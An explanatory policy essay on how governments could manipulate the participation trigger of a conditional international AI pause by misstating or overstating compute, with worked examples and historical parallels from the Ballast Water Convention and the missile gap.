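# How states could manipulate the trigger of a conditional AI pause, and which trigger designs resist it

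## What is a conditional pause trigger, and who would want to game it?

A conditional AI pause is an agreement between states to halt some part of AI development, usually the training of the largest models, that takes effect only once enough states have joined. The trigger is the rule that defines "enough". Signatories may keep training until they meet the trigger, when the duty to stop begins for all of them on the same day.

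States have a reason to attach such a condition, because a state that stops alone gains very little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think a pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their estimates are loose, and they measure the time a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stopped, which may still be far from superintelligence.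 Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a similar gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models. On either figure, a government that stops first gives up its lead for perhaps half a year's delay, a risk it avoids by promising to stop only if the others stop.

The condition also means that a state gives up nothing on the day it joins, so its government can take credit for joining while betting that the trigger won't be met. Another government may want the pause to start soon and stop everyone else. Gaming a trigger means pushing the count over or under the threshold by some means other than an honest decision to join or stay out. A government that openly refuses to sign is not gaming the trigger, and neither is one that persuades a large AI power to join a pause if that power intends to comply.

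People who write about AI policy often use "conditional pause" in a different sense, in which developers continue until tests show that a model has some dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other machines and running there unaided, and then stop. That kind of rule gives a developer a reason to make its model look weak in testing, whereas a participation trigger gives governments a reason to distort the count of states or chips. One agreement could contain both conditions, so that signatories stop when models become dangerous and enough states have joined, but it would then be open to both kinds of cheating.

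### From signature to activation

After a government's announcement, four legal steps remain before a data centre stops training. The first is signature by a representative, which in most large treaties signals support but does not yet bind the state to the terms. The second is ratification, in which the state formally accepts the terms as binding, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that joins late can usually accede, which replaces both signature and ratification. The third step is entry into force, the date on which the treaty becomes law among the states that have accepted it. The fourth is activation, when the pause itself starts.

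For the purposes of a trigger, a signatory is a state that has accepted the agreement as binding. Newspapers use the word as soon as a state's minister signs, but a trigger that counted signatures alone would start a pause among states whose parliaments had not yet agreed.

In the simplest design, entry into force and activation fall on the same day, but there is a good argument for separating them. If the trigger depends on how many chips the signatories hold, somebody has to count the chips before anyone can tell whether the pause has begun, so the duties to report and to admit inspectors would have to apply before the duty to pause does.

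The inspectors would count AI compute, the processing capacity of chips suited to training and running AI models. Scher and colleagues measure it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The chips sit in clusters, which are sets of chips networked together to work on the same job. A company from one country may own a cluster in a second, hire an operator from a third and rent the capacity to users in a fourth. An agreement therefore needs a counting rule that assigns each cluster to a state by location, owner, operator or user.

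### Four kinds of trigger

The designs differ in what they count:

- Signatories meet a head-count trigger when a set number of states has joined, however much or little compute those states have.
- They meet a compute-share trigger when together they hold a set share of the world's AI compute.
- A named-state trigger requires every state on a list to join. One absentee is enough to stop it.
- A compound trigger sets two or more conditions, for instance a share of compute and a list of names, and all of them must hold.

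Drafters also have to decide what happens if participation later falls. A lapse condition ends the pause when the signatories drop back below the trigger. Without one, a pause that began properly continues even if half the compute it covered has since moved abroad, but including one lets states end the pause with any tactic that could have prevented it. Precedent seems to offer little help. Finke reviewed the termination terms of a group of arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with a criterion that voids the whole treaty. The terms mostly regulate how a single dissatisfied state may leave.

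### Five states and a 75% line

The tactics are easier to compare in a hypothetical world with 100 units of AI compute. State A holds 45 units, B 25, C 12, D 10 and E 8. Sixty other states hold so little that their share is rounded to zero. The agreement has a compute-share trigger of at least 75%, and each cluster counts toward the state where it is located.

In Case 1, A and B have signed. They hold 70 units, five short of the trigger, so everybody may go on training. In Case 2, E has also signed, which raises the total to 78 and activates the pause. The pause covers A, B and E, but not C and D, which hold the other 22 units.

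No group can reach the threshold without A, because the other four hold only 55. Without B, the other four hold exactly 75, so B has a veto if the rule is "more than 75%" but not if it is "at least 75%". In Case 1, any one of C, D and E could complete the count, bringing it to 82, 80 or 78. E, the smallest of the five, can therefore trigger a pause that stops A, which has more than five times as much compute.

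Other triggers would produce different results in the same two cases. A named-state trigger listing A, B and C would leave the pause inactive in both. A compound trigger requiring 75% of compute and the membership of both A and B would activate in Case 2. A head-count trigger of forty states would be far from met with two or three members, but forty of the small states could meet it without any of the five.

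All these figures are true shares, but a real trigger would use declared or estimated ones. A share is the signatories' compute divided by the world's, so an error in any state's figure changes the result, even if that state never signed. This arithmetic shows which manipulations could work, but whether a government would attempt them depends on its motives.

### Three motives

The first motive for gaming the trigger is to activate the pause early, so that it binds a state's rivals while the state itself stays outside. In Case 1, C has not signed and does not intend to. If the pause activates anyway, A and B must stop while C continues. C is then the "next closest actor" in the estimate by Scher and colleagues, perhaps a couple of years behind rivals that are no longer advancing. C would therefore like the count to reach 75 without its own signature.

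The appeal of staying outside the agreement depends on its other terms. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make staying out unpleasant. Members would withhold AI chips from non-members, and an article on "Protective Actions" would allow measures from sanctions up to sabotage and military strikes against any state, member or not, that was building superintelligence. A milder pause, with no penalties for outsiders, would leave C's incentive intact.

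A state also gains more from a false activation if the pause is slow to undo. Suppose A discovers, a month into the pause, that the signatories never held 75%. The MIRI draft lets a party withdraw only after 12 months' notice, during which it must disable its larger clusters or place them under approved control. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how fast an outsider could build a frontier data centre (the quickest so far took around four months). Under either notice period, C would gain months unless the agreement had a separate remedy for a miscounted trigger.

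The second motive is to keep the pause from activating. A has the largest lead to lose, so it might sign to protect its reputation but work to hold the total at 70. A non-signatory such as D might also work to block the pause if it expected heavy pressure to join once one was running. Blocking is hard to notice because a sabotaged pause looks, from outside, much like one that never had enough support. In Case 2 the margin is three units, so a determined blocker would not have to shift much.

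The third is to appear bound while carrying on, as E does in Case 2 after signing. Membership is valuable in the scheme by Scher and colleagues, who suggest attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would allow only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence. Greater rewards for joining give a false member more to gain. This is partly ordinary treaty cheating, but it also affects the trigger, because the cluster that E hides from inspectors is missing from the count, and a cluster that E sends abroad changes the count too.

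A government can have more than one of these motives at different times. It might try to block the pause, fail, and then settle for appearing to be bound by it.

All three motives face a serious objection. Scher and colleagues regard the race to superintelligence as lose-lose, because if C builds a system it cannot control, C's own population dies with everyone else's. A government that believed this would gain nothing from stopping its rivals and continuing alone. Gaming the trigger makes sense for a government that thinks the danger is small, distant, or manageable in its own hands. The disagreement over motives is therefore about how many governments would hold that view when they signed. Scher and colleagues do not rely on everyone being persuaded. They expect each side to suspect the other of hiding chips, and their draft includes short-notice inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

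The tactics available to such a government serve some motives better than others. In the last row, a token signature means that a state with little or no AI compute to restrain joins the agreement. Except where it names another trigger, the table assumes a compute-share trigger that counts compute by location.

| Tactic | Activate the pause and stay outside | Keep the pause from activating | Appear bound while carrying on |
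|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating one's own compute | Yes, if a non-signatory declares too little | Yes, if a signatory declares too little or a non-signatory too much | Yes, if a signatory runs undeclared clusters |
| Overstating a rival's compute | Weakly, and only if the rival has signed | Yes, if the rival has not signed | No |
| Letting clusters move to non-signatories | No, the share falls | Yes | Yes, the work continues abroad |
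| Recruiting token signatures | Yes, under a head-count trigger | No | Partly: a member with no chips at home can rent them abroad |

The first row is the least intuitive because falsely declaring too few chips brings the pause closer when C does it and pushes it away when A does.

### Participation terms in current proposals

The most detailed pause proposals do not specify a trigger. Scher and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two states form the first Executive Council, all of the council's proactive decisions need their consensus, and other countries join over time. Scher and colleagues argue in their commentary that no agreement would be viable without both. This amounts to a named-state trigger with two states on the list, but the draft agreement does not include it as a clause. The articles on purpose, definitions, the coalition, amendment and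 withdrawal set no participation condition for the agreement to start, even though the first review conference is due three years after "entry into force".

The web version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, replaces the two-power council with a larger international agency. None of its fifteen articles deals with entry into force or sets a numerical participation threshold. The drafters warn that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, so they more likely overlooked these provisions than chose to leave them out.

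Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty that doesn't say when it enters into force does so once all the negotiating states have accepted it as binding. For a pause, this default would amount to a named-state trigger that lists every negotiating state. Any one of them could hold up the pause by delaying ratification, without misreporting its chips.

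Adding a compute-share trigger to the MIRI text would require an earlier verified count of compute than the text provides. The web draft gives each party 120 days after entry into force to submit a register of its clusters, so the verified count would arrive about four months after it was needed. Scher and colleagues expect some voluntary disclosure and intelligence gathering before then. In the staged path they sketch, the United States and China would also exchange confidential yearly reports on the locations and capacities of data centres before accepting any limits. A trigger could use such figures, but they would come from only two countries, and a world total has to include every country.

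Taiwan poses a separate problem because it produces most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes ordinary membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement similar to Taiwan's position on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors. A trigger would then need a rule on whether compute in Taiwan counts towards the signatories' share, since Taiwan would have declared that it adheres to the agreement without formally joining it.

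Finke assumes that the NATO members and China are in the agreement, and that some states outside it have much less AI capability, though enough to matter. His paper is about how a pause should loosen or end, but it is relevant here because Finke thinks a likely reason for leaving would be that a non-signatory had gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. A lapse condition would provide for a related worry in the treaty in advance.

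Governments have agreed to far less than these drafts propose. In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry described both talks on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. On 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing the content as prompt warnings about serious incidents, an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, and human judgment in command of the technology.

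The latest result is narrower still. Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed, at their November meeting in China, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The article also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and a call from Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. As quoted, her demand is not conditional on what other countries do.

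No official in these accounts mentions a participation condition. A third government may have proposed one with less publicity, but the two states that any compute-share trigger would most depend on are discussing other things. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks the modest September results may be close to the most that the relationship can bear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks that even for the incident channel, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on what is serious enough to pass on. A compute-share trigger would need the same kind of domestic reporting for chips, from every state that has them.

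## How can a state move the trigger by misstating its own compute?

A compute-share trigger compares two totals. Let S be the compute that signatories declare and N the compute that non-signatories declare. The signatories' share of the world is then

share = S / (S + N)

The signatories' share of compute is S/(S + N), where S is the signatories' declared compute and N is the non-signatories'. A non-signatory that declares too little shrinks only the denominator, so the share looks larger. A signatory that declares too little reduces the numerator and the denominator by the same amount, and the share falls because that amount is a larger fraction of the smaller numerator.

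In Case 1, A and B hold 70 of the world's 100 units and need 75%. Suppose C, still outside, hides 6.7 of its 12 units. A and B then appear to hold 75% of a world total of 93.3 units, and the pause activates without C. To reach 75% by overstating their own compute instead, A and B would have to invent 20 units, which would give them 90 of 120.

In Case 2, where the true share is 78%, A can block activation only by hiding more than 12 of its 45 units, because hiding exactly 12 makes the share 66/88, or 75%, which still meets the threshold. C could block activation from outside by reporting a little over 4 units that it doesn't have.

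| Who misstates | Case | Units needed | Apparent share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, a non-signatory, hides chips | 1 | 6.7 | 70/93.3 = 75% | Activates the pause |
| A and B, signatories, invent chips | 1 | 20 | 90/120 = 75% | Activates the pause |
| A, a signatory, hides chips | 2 | Just over 12 | Just under 66/88 = 75% | Blocks the pause |
| C, a non-signatory, invents chips | 2 | Just over 4 | Just under 78/104 = 75% | Blocks the pause |

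In both cases the signatories have to misstate three times as much as the non-signatory, and a little algebra shows why. Call the threshold t. The pause activates when S / (S + N) ≥ t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

S ≥ [t / (1 − t)] × N

At a threshold of 75%, the bracket equals 3, so the signatories need three units of compute for every unit that non-signatories hold. One unit misstated by a non-signatory therefore moves the result as far as three units misstated by a signatory. A non-signatory's unit counts the same as a signatory's at a threshold of 50%, twice as much at two-thirds, and nine times as much at 90%.

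The higher the threshold, the more the trigger depends on compute figures for states that have accepted no duty to report. This is a problem for drafters, who may well prefer a high threshold because the pause would then cover nearly everyone. Under the web draft from If Anyone Builds It, for example, only parties file registers of their clusters. Somebody would have to estimate the compute held by other states, and that estimate could be inflated.

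A non-signatory can't hide more chips than it has, which limits the tactic. If C declared nothing, the world would appear to hold 88 units, and the signatories would still need to hold 66 to reach 75%. In general, a non-signatory with a true share c can activate the pause alone only if the signatories' true share is at least t × (1 − c). C must also hide more than half of its compute in Case 1, while A needs to hide only about 27% of its own in Case 2. C could hide less if D and E helped, since the three would achieve the same effect by each hiding 22% of their compute.

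Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so 6.7% of it is about 1.1 million. A state could not hide that much compute in a small building, but a large country might be able to hide a third of its data centres.

Small signatories have less power to block. If E hid all 8 of its units in Case 2, the share would still be 70/92, or 76%. If E openly left the agreement, the share would drop to 70%, because its units would still count in the world total.

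A has another reason to hide compute, even if it hides too little to block the pause. If it hides 10 units in Case 2, the share is 68/90, just under 76%, and the pause activates. A is then bound by the pause, but it has 10 units that the inspectors don't know about.

### Dropping below a size limit

Drafters might try to prevent C from staying outside while A and B stop by writing a compound trigger that requires both 75% of compute and the signature of every state with more than 10 units. A, B and C would then have to sign, but D would not, because it has exactly 10 units.

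In Case 2 the signatories meet the 75% threshold, but the pause doesn't start because C hasn't signed. C then declares only 9 units, hiding three, a quarter of what it has. It is no longer above the limit, so the agreement no longer requires its signature, and the signatories' share rises to 78/97, or about 80%. The pause starts without C, even though the signature condition was meant to bring C in.

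D can use the same rule to block the pause. It declares 11 units instead of 10, becomes a required state, and refuses to sign. One invented unit gives it a veto, whereas under the plain 75% rule it would have had to invent more than 4. Any state near the size limit can choose whether it is required by slightly misstating its compute. Naming the required states in the treaty would prevent this, though the list would go out of date as countries build more compute.

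### Choosing a convenient definition

A government can misstate its compute by picking a favourable definition, and it would have many to choose from because compute is hard to define. It can defend the resulting figure in public, whereas lying about its chips risks exposure.

Numerical precision matters most. Chips do more operations a second when they work with shorter numbers, so a compute total is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the numbers used. Dongarra (2026) gives the peak speed of the LX2, a Chinese processor, as 60.3 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, 120.6 at 32 bits and 241.2 at 16 bits. If all of C's compute consisted of these processors, and C reported it at 64 bits while everyone else used 16, its 12 units would count as only 3, which is more than enough to activate the pause in Case 1. Reporting at 32 bits would leave C with 6 units and the signatories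 with 74.5%, half a point short of the threshold.

The MIRI web draft mostly solves this by defining an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, "or" a Total Processing Performance of 15,840. Total Processing Performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The LX2 scores about 3,860 at all three precisions, or 0.24 of an H100-equivalent, so its owner gains nothing by switching between them.

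The draft allows H100-equivalents to be measured by 16-bit performance or by Total Processing Performance, but doesn't specify which test prevails when they disagree. A chip that runs at 495 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits would count as half an H100-equivalent by the 16-bit test, but a whole one by Total Processing Performance at 8 bits. A state with many such chips could therefore halve its declaration by choosing the 16-bit test, and cite the draft as justification.

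Even the term "H100-equivalent" is ambiguous. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI chips, also uses it, but compares chips by their 8-bit speed and substitutes the 16-bit speed for chips that can't work at 8 bits. Taken literally, that rule would measure a 16-bit-only chip against the H100's 8-bit speed. An H100 runs roughly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the chip would count for about half as much as it does in the MIRI draft.

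Speed is also only part of what makes a chip useful. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a supply-side estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, includes about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. They amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running trained models, because it has so much memory bandwidth. The low figure may be fair for a pause on training, but a signatory that wanted to keep China's figure high would argue for a unit that included memory.

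China's official statistics show how much a change of unit can alter a national total. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) measures computing capacity in EFLOPS, or quintillions of operations a second. The glossary of its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) includes general-purpose computing, supercomputing and "intelligent" computing (roughly, AI compute) in the total, but doesn't specify a numerical precision for any of them. China Daily (2025) reported the ministry's total for the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS, of which 90 were intelligent computing. For the first quarter of 2025, Digital China Summit (2025) gave the ministry's figure for intelligent computing as 748 EFLOPS, or 35% of the total. Together, these figures would imply that the total grew from 280 to about 2,140 EFLOPS in three months.

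No country multiplies its data centres by seven or eight in a quarter, so the ministry most likely changed its unit, probably to 16-bit operations, though neither report mentions a change. Later figures fit this reading. CGTN (2026) labels the official total for March 2026, 1,880 EFLOPS, as 16-bit. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, which converts to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at 16 bits. That is reasonably close to ChinaTalk's independent estimate for chips inside China, which adds up to about 1.8 million.

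An analyst who took both official figures as 16-bit totals would have estimated China's compute at 91,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 756,000 three months later, about 8.3 times as much. There is no sign that anyone meant to deceive with these figures, and no pause depended on them. In Case 1, C needs to shrink its declaration by a factor of only 2.25 to activate the pause.

### Which chips belong in the total

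Once states agree on a unit, they still have to agree on what to count. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, publishes two totals for the same country and year. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), a report on computing power, puts China's 2023 total at 230 EFLOPS based on its data centres and 435 based on the servers shipped over six years. An earlier edition, which CSET (2022) translated, also gives two totals for 2021, 140 EFLOPS by one method and 202 by the other. A government could report whichever total suited it and cite CAICT for either.

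A state could leave chips in storage out of its count and truthfully argue that they aren't training anything. Epoch AI counts chips roughly when the manufacturer delivers them, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on, and leaves out stock that Nvidia and others have not yet sold. The MIRI draft treaty is stricter, counting surplus and even broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. However, this rule applies only to parties once the treaty is in force, and only to sets of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Parties may not split up clusters to get below that threshold, but a government could do so before it joins, and a non-signatory could do so at any time.

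A state could also understate its compute by exploiting the definition of an AI chip. The draft covers circuits designed mainly for AI, allows for other hardware that people can effectively repurpose, and leaves a precise definition to an annex. The LX2 would be a hard case for that definition because it is a general-purpose processor with 304 cores, but has matrix units suited to training AI models. A state could classify it as scientific computing hardware to keep its total small.

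States have an even better excuse for not declaring military clusters, since few governments would want to list them. The MIRI draft doesn't exempt military clusters from the register, although it lets inspectors verify clusters differently depending on how sensitive they are for national security. Negotiators of a real treaty might well exempt some sites altogether. If 3 of C's 12 units were military, such an exemption would let C honestly declare only 9 units and fall below the size limit in the compound trigger above.

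Counting planned capacity, by contrast, inflates a total. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), a ranking from a data centre company, lists the United States at 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Stanford HAI's total for the whole world. That figure probably includes sites that companies have announced but not yet built. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also use Epoch's data, chart existing and planned clusters separately, and leave China out of the planned chart because they know too little about its projects.

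States may be tempted to overstate their compute more often than to hide it. Governments like to publish large compute totals as a sign of progress, and a non-signatory that does this makes a pause less likely to start, even if unintentionally. The Chinese ministry reported that computing facilities used 71.4% of their racks in mid-2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). If this means that equipment filled 71.4% of the racks, a state with the same occupancy could add 40% to its total by counting the empty racks as full. In Case 2, that would raise C from 12 units to 16.8 and lower the signatories' share to 74.4%, so the pause would not start.

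Whether a state must declare the chips it uses abroad depends on the counting rule. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which roughly 1 million are in other countries, where Chinese companies rent or operate them. These chips count toward the total of the host country, such as Malaysia, if the agreement counts compute by location, and toward China's if it counts by user. The MIRI draft refers to clusters within a party's "jurisdiction", which a lawyer could read as territory or stretch to cover the foreign property of domestic companies. While the wording stays this vague, the host and the user can each justify leaving the same chips out of their declarations.

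Smuggled chips are a different problem, because a state can't declare them without admitting it has them. *Geopolitics of AI* reports Epoch AI's estimate that people physically moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. A Chinese official drawing up a declaration would have to either leave these chips out and report a false total, or include them and accept the embarrassment. An amnesty for past purchases might help, but the United States would have to agree to it.

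### Old figures

A declaration that was accurate when a government made it can mislead once it is out of date. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the pause activates in Case 1 if C, D and E report accurate figures that are about two and a half months older than those of A and B. If only C's figure were out of date, it would need to be about eight months old. More recent growth may be slower. Epoch AI estimates that the new capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole stock grew at that rate, the three states' figures would need to be a little over three months older than those of A and B.

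The MIRI draft asks parties to update their registers at least every 90 days. Suppose a trigger used those registers, and A's figure was 90 days old while the others' were current. At Stanford HAI's growth rate, A's 45 units would appear as about 33.5. This would hide about 11.5 units, but A would need to hide just over 12 to block the pause in Case 2. Requiring every state to report its holdings for the same date would remove most of this advantage, at least for the states that report.

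### The ballast water count

No AI agreement has tested this yet, but shipping offers a close parallel. Ships take on ballast water for stability and release it at their destination, often with foreign species in it. In 2004 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention to control this. Its trigger combined a number of states with a share of shipping capacity. The convention would enter into force 12 months after at least 30 states had ratified it, provided that their fleets made up 35% of the world's merchant tonnage.

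The required number of states was easy to reach, but the required share took 12 years. In November 2015, Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana joined during an IMO assembly, bringing the total to 47 states. When Indonesia handed in its ratification on the 24th, the IMO's Secretary-General announced that the states might have reached the threshold, according to a notice to clients from ABS (2015), a company that certifies ships. Industry sources told Seatrade Maritime News (2015) that the margin could be as small as 0.02% to 0.03%. Members had held only about 32.8% before Indonesia joined, and an IMO spokesperson quoted in Seatrade Maritime News said that staff were checking the exact size of the Indonesian fleet and expected a result that week.

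The answer took until the new year, for reasons IMO (2015) explained in December. IHS Maritime & Trade, a commercial data firm, normally supplied tonnage figures twice a year. The figures as at 31 December were for treaty purposes, and those as at 30 June were for calculating member states' dues to the organisation. The figures that seemed to show success came from the June set. States had until the end of October to confirm their tonnage, and some of the data had gone to the IMO unverified. Some parties had also gained ships between June and November, while others had lost them. The Secretary-General therefore ordered a complete check of the tonnage as it stood when the three states joined.

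The convention would have entered into force on 24 November 2016 if the count had held up, but IMO announced in *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* (2016) that the 47 states held at most 34.56% of world tonnage. The completed check put their share at 34.35% as of 31 December 2015, according to Navigator Magazine's *Verification of tonnage figures for BWM Convention completed* (2016). Finland joined on 8 September 2016, which took the total past the threshold, to 52 parties with 35.1441% of world tonnage (IMO, 2016). The convention entered into force a year later.

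This was measurement error. These accounts contain no accusation that Indonesia or any other state misstated its fleet, and there is no proof of fraud. If anything, a state whose dues rise with its tonnage has some reason to keep the figure down. The case shows how large an honest error can be even when a specialist firm tracks big, registered objects. The states were perhaps 0.03 of a point above the line in the provisional figures, but at least 0.44 below it after the check. Even Finland's margin, 0.14 of a point, was less than a third of that correction.

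AI compute is harder to count than ships, and estimates of it already contain errors large enough to affect the trigger. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%. If an equal error added 5 units to the non-signatories in Case 2, the signatories' share would fall from 78% to 74.3% and the pause would not start, even though nobody had cheated. A government could also misstate its compute deliberately and claim it had made a mistake, and it would be hard to tell the difference.

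The IMO also had time for its check. News that the check was complete came about 12 weeks after Indonesia's ratification, and shipowners had a further year's notice before the rules applied. At Stanford HAI's growth rate, the world's AI compute would grow by about 30% in those 12 weeks, so the total would be out of date before inspectors finished checking it. They could still establish the share on the original date, as the IMO did, but the states would have to decide beforehand whether training could continue during the check.

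A threshold therefore needs some distance from the share that the signatories are likely to hold. With a 75% trigger and a coalition at 74% or 76%, the outcome depends on how compute is counted. The United States alone may already be close to 75%. Epoch AI's customs analysis suggests that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up there. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch total of about 20 million H100-equivalents for the world, which would put some 14.4 million of them in the United States. If the United States were the only signatory, it would appear to reach 75% once the other countries left about 800,000 H100-equivalents out of their declarations. The figures come from different datasets, so this is only a rough estimate, but 800,000 falls well within Epoch's range for the chips smuggled into China.

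## How can a state stall a pause by overstating its rivals' compute?

Non-signatories have no duty to report their chips, so someone has to estimate their holdings, and the signatories will want a say in the estimate. Suppose A has signed in Case 2 and regrets it. The signatories hold 78 units, and the non-signatories C and D hold 22. If A persuades everyone that C has 16 units instead of 12, the world total rises to 104 and the signatories' share falls to exactly 75%, so any larger overstatement would block the pause.

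To get the same result by hiding its own chips, A would have to hide three times as many units. Overstating C's compute is also safer, because inspectors who search A's data centres might find hidden chips but can't find anything there that disproves a claim about C. A can keep calling for a pause in public while saying that the coalition is still too small. If the agreement has a lapse condition, A can make the same claim after activation to end the pause.

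Overstating the compute of a rival that has signed brings activation closer. In Case 1, C might claim that B has more chips than it declares, hoping that A and B will have to stop. But C would have to invent 20 units, because they would also raise the world total, and B could disprove the claim by opening its data centres to inspectors. Overstating rivals' compute is therefore far more useful for blocking a pause than for starting one, unless the share is already close to the threshold. At a true share of 74.5%, two invented units would be enough to start a pause.

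### Worst-case estimates

A may overestimate C's compute without lying. Defence planners often estimate the most that a rival could have, because missing a real threat would hurt them more than preparing for one that doesn't exist. But a trigger depends on how much compute C actually has, so a worst-case figure makes the signatories' share look too small.

This would not matter if A were equally cautious about every state, because raising every state's figure by a third leaves the share at 78%. But signatories report their clusters and admit inspectors, while non-signatories do neither, so the range of plausible figures is much wider for C than for B. An honest analyst who takes the top of each range will overstate C's compute by more than B's, and the calculated share will be too low.

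If the evidence is secret, outsiders see only the final number, so they struggle to tell this kind of caution from deliberate inflation. They can't check whether A's analysts also had a lower central estimate, or whether A counted doubtful sites in C that it would have ignored in B. A's interest in a high figure is only weak evidence of dishonesty.

### The missile gap

The United States made a mistake of this kind about Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and it launched the first satellites in the following weeks. American intelligence agencies then argued for four years about how many of these missiles the Soviets had and would have. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, set the agencies' forecasts of February 1960 beside the number of launchers that later analysis established:

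| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

A trigger would use present holdings rather than forecasts, but the agencies also estimated present holdings badly. In June 1961, their joint estimate for mid-1961 was 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force thought there were at least 120, while the Army and Navy said "a few".

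Satellite images settled most of the argument. The first usable photographs of the Soviet Union came in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 better ones had shown analysts what a launch complex looked like and where some were. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel passing documents to the CIA and the British, also told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force still dissented, holding that there had been about 50 in mid-1961.

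The high figures helped Air Force generals challenge President Eisenhower's defence policy, with support from influential senators. One of those senators, John F. Kennedy, blamed the administration for the missile gap during his 1960 presidential campaign, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. The figures also helped the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted other countries to believe in a missile force that he didn't have.

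Discarding every estimate from an interested party can mean losing the most accurate one. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. That presumably includes the dissents of the Army and Navy, whose low figures came closest to the truth.

The Air Force did not necessarily invent its numbers. Its officers believed that the agencies were failing to find missiles that existed, which was hard to refute because American spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. The agencies had also changed what they were estimating. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said that there was no gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Senators wanted to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. A government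 that regretted joining a pause could make the opposite switch without new evidence, from estimating how much compute C has to estimating how much it could have.

### Estimates of China's chips

Public estimates of China's AI chips have also differed widely, although no pause depends on them yet. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make "at or below 200,000" of its Ascend chips that year, according to Swarajya. Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he was responding to lawmakers who feared that China was catching up. His department administers the export controls, so a low figure reflected well on it, though he also warned Congress against a false sense of security.

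Nvidia gave the US government a figure five times as high. Its report, which The Wire China reviewed, estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025. Nvidia wanted permission to sell its chips in China, and argued that Huawei would otherwise dominate the market.

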